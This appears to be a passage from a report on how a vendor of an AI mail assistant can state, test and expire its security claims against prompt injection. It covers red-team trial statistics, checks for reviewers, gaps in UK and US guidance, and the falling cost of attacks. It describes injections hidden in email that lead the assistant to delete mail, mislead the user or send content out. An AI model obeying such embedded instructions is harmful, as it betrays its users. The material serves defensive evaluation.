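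| Cost | A skilled outsider who wants one person's mailbox, has $10,000 and can practise on their own subscription without limit | At least three in four need more than 40 hours to find a working injection, which deters those who would give up after a week. Repeating it takes minutes. | 12 experts who knew the design; the fastest took 80 hours |
| Detection | The same outsider | Staff notice at least 90% of successful injections within an hour and block the wording for all customers within four. | 30 staged attacks that testers tried to hide; staff met both times in every case |
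| Containment | The same outsider, in full control of the assistant | No mail or calendar content leaves the company through the assistant. | Testers took the assistant's place and tried every exit; nothing arrived outside |

Each trial behind the prevention claim simulates one attacker, with a randomly chosen mailbox and 15 randomly chosen injections, so the vendor doesn't have to assume that the 15 messages succeed or fail independently. With no successes in 300 trials, the vendor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attackers succeed. If someone attacks all 20,000 of the service's mailboxes this way, up to 200 could still be affected.

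The cost claim is weaker than the 80 hours might suggest. If all of n experts take longer than a certain time, the share s of similar attackers who would be faster could still be as high as

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 12 experts, that is 22%, which is why the vendor promises something about only three attackers in four. A single expert who took 80 hours would leave open that 95% of attackers are faster. The test is also expensive. At $100 an hour, 12 experts who each work for at least 80 hours cost at least $96,000. A small vendor might do better to drop the cost claim and spend its money on containment, which a few testers can check in days.

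Few buyers will study two tables, so the vendor also needs a short version that still states the weaknesses. It might read: "Hidden instructions can't make this assistant send your mail outside your company. Published attacks rarely work on it. A skilled attacker who spends a few weeks targeting your mailbox could probably make the assistant delete mail or mislead you. We make no promise about attacks by governments or your own colleagues."

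### Checks for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge another vendor's statement can look for these faults:

| Fault | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A success rate has no number of attempts | A bare percentage "of attacks" | The chance of success within the number of tries the attacker has |
| The testers are weaker than the attacker | The vendor names organised criminals but tested a fixed list of prompts | The testers' skill, tools, hours and knowledge of the design |
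| An average hides a weak domain | One figure for several tasks or fields of misuse | The worst result, with the number of tests behind it |
| A cost deters nobody in particular | Dollars or hours with no attacker beside them | Who would stop at that cost, and the evidence |
| Detection has no response time | "Detects 95% of attacks", and no hours or minutes | The time from attack to alert and from alert to block |
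| A footnote contains an exclusion | The main text covers "insiders", and a definition further down removes most of them | The exclusion next to the claim |

An average success rate can badly understate the risk because an attacker can choose the task. Suppose a vendor runs 100 attacks on each of four tasks, and eight succeed, all of them when the assistant handles invoices. The average success rate is 2%, so a buyer would estimate a 26% chance of at least one success in 15 independent tries. An attacker who sends only invoices has a 71% chance. Based on its experiments on agent hijacking, CAISI recommends looking at results for individual tasks as well as the total. FAR.AI would have hidden a weakness in Grok 4.5 in the same way if it had reported only the result for biology.

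It is harder to judge whether the testers were good enough. Clymer and colleagues require a red team with at least the means of the expected attacker, but a reviewer may have only the vendor's description of the team. The reviewer can learn something from how the testers spent their time. If they sent thousands of ready-made prompts in an afternoon and never changed their approach after a failure, they didn't imitate a targeted attacker, whatever their qualifications.

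### What the UK and US guidance leaves out

Government guidance in both countries covers some of the ten fields. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan justify relying on the safeguards. The list should include measures that keep the other safeguards working over time, which developers might otherwise leave out because those measures don't block attacks directly. UK AISI also wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence.

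The first step can produce an overly broad promise. UK AISI suggests turning a rule that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with a model into a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. Read literally, that is a claim to stop everybody. UK AISI calls it valuable to add the attackers and the assumptions, but without them hardly any developer could show it had met the requirement. The five steps, as UK AISI summarises them, also omit the number of attempts, the response time, the attackers excluded, the theft of model weights and the harm to expect if the safeguards fail. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the last of these by introducing the safety case from Clymer and colleagues, which converts red-team results into a yearly risk.

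NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is most useful for describing the attacker. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include stealing information, making a system misbehave, misusing it and making it unavailable. The mail assistant's statement omits the last of these. A hidden instruction could make the assistant fail at every task without stealing anything, so the vendor should add loss of service to the harms it lists.

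The taxonomy also separates two kinds of access that an "outsider" could have. A stranger who emails the user can change what the model reads, which Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. Someone who can question the model and see its answers has query access. The stranger can also get query access by subscribing to the same assistant and watching how it responds to each draft of an injection. Testers who couldn't do this would overestimate the effort needed by an attacker who can.

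Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend how much risk to accept or how an organisation should decide whether to use a system. Their categories also leave out the attacker's money, time and number of attempts, so an "attacker with query access" could be a student with one account or a state with thousands. They observe that testing before release can make an attack take more effort than attackers can or will put in. To claim this about a particular product, a vendor still needs to measure that effort and estimate the attacker's limit.

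They do suggest evaluating a defence's robustness together with properties such as accuracy, since improving one may worsen another. The ten fields could easily leave this out, so the mail assistant's vendor should also report how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed on the settings it tested.

A vendor may object that so much detail would help attackers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues agree that test results can guide an adversary by revealing a model's unintended behaviour. UK AISI accepts that developers don't have to share every detail with everyone, and sees value in publishing redacted versions. The vendor could let only an independent reviewer see the injections that nearly worked. It has much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, the exclusions or the expiry date, since a buyer needs all of these and an attacker gains little from them.

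### Why a measured cost falls

The 12 experts used the tools available in autumn 2026. Attackers will have better ones a year later, so an attack will probably take them less effort even if the vendor changes nothing.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates the length of cyber task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the figure for the leading models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks nearly 3 times as long and the second nearly 6 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

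The recent figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them. UK AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do.

A vendor shouldn't conclude that a 40-hour attack on its assistant will take a sixth of the effort in a year. A model may complete a longer task only at great expense. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with the computing used during an attack, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing by the same factor. As an invented example, if ten times the computing gets a model four steps further into an attack, getting eight steps further takes a hundred times as much. The paper tested models on simulated networks that had no active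 defenders, and the models started with access to those networks. Attacking such a network also takes different skills from writing an email that fools an assistant.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, examines models that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the shorter cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

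Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well on the long attacks, so an attacker who needs one can't choose a model on price alone. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the actual cost of running an open model may differ.

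UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the two open models. If the cost claim for the mail assistant had relied on AI companies refusing to help attackers write injections, it might have stayed true only until a capable open model appeared.

The lag between open and frontier models could grow again. UK AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did significantly worse than the newest frontier models. It still outperformed GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so the best model an attacker could download had improved again within weeks.

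### Set the expiry date

None of these measurements gives the rate at which attacks on one particular mail assistant become easier. The vendor has to find that by repeating its own test with testers who use current AI tools. If the hours needed halve every h months, a claim lasts for

T = h × log₂(H₀ ÷ H)

months, where H₀ is the number of hours measured and H the number promised. Suppose the fastest expert took 160 hours in April and 80 hours in October. The effort has halved in six months, so a promise of 40 hours should hold for another six. With only two measurements, each of which depends on one fast expert, the vendor would be wise to allow less. At three months, the date in the statement, the trend predicts about 57 hours. Had the vendor promised the full 80 hours, the formula would give the claim no lifetime at all.

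### What ends a claim early

The formula assumes that the effort an attack takes declines gradually, but if someone publishes a working injection the day after the tests, it falls from 80 hours to a few minutes. The statement therefore needs to list the events that would end a claim before its end date. The vendor can find these events by asking what would make each field untrue.

| Event | What is no longer true | Claims to withdraw until a new test |
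|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the old one | Testers attacked the product now on sale | Prevention, cost, detection |
| A published attack that works on the assistant | Finding an injection takes skill and time | Prevention, cost |
| A new tool or permission | The list of exits and possible harms is complete | All four |
| A cheaper attacker, for example after the release of a better open model | The testers' tools were as good as the attacker's | Cost |

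The containment claim remains true after three of these events because it assumes that the attacker controls the assistant. The prevention claim can become false more easily than it seems, because it covers published injections and each new one adds to what the vendor has promised to stop. The vendor could limit the claim to injections published before 1 October, but it would then cover fewer real attacks each week.

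A model can change without a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had solved in UK AISI's earlier tests. A mail vendor that rents its model from another company might not notice such a change, so the statement assumes that the supplier announces it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists other reasons to test again, including new agent frameworks, newly discovered ways around safeguards, and the launch of a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. Under the EU's code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers should also update their safety frameworks after incidents. For the mail assistant, a successful attack on a customer should have the same effect as a published attack.

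Some vendors update their models so often that a strict rule would leave them without a valid statement for much of the year. The mail vendor can automate the 300 trials and repeat them after every update, but it can't hire 12 experts each time. A panel of three would be a poor substitute, because even if all three needed more than 40 hours, up to 63% of similar attackers might still be faster. The vendor could renew the prevention claim with each update and suspend the claim about attack time until the next full test.

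Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise defenders to record, for each weakness in a product, which parts of the AI an attacker could read or change by exploiting it. If someone later publishes an attack that depends on altering the documents an assistant searches, for example, the vendor can look up whether an outsider could alter them, without analysing the whole product again.

A vendor has little incentive to look for events that void its claims, so outsiders should be able to trigger their withdrawal. The mail vendor could promise that if anyone submits an injection that works on at least 5 of 10 test mailboxes, it will suspend the prevention and cost claims within a day and notify every customer. A customer could then stop the assistant from deleting mail until the vendor fixes the weakness and retests.
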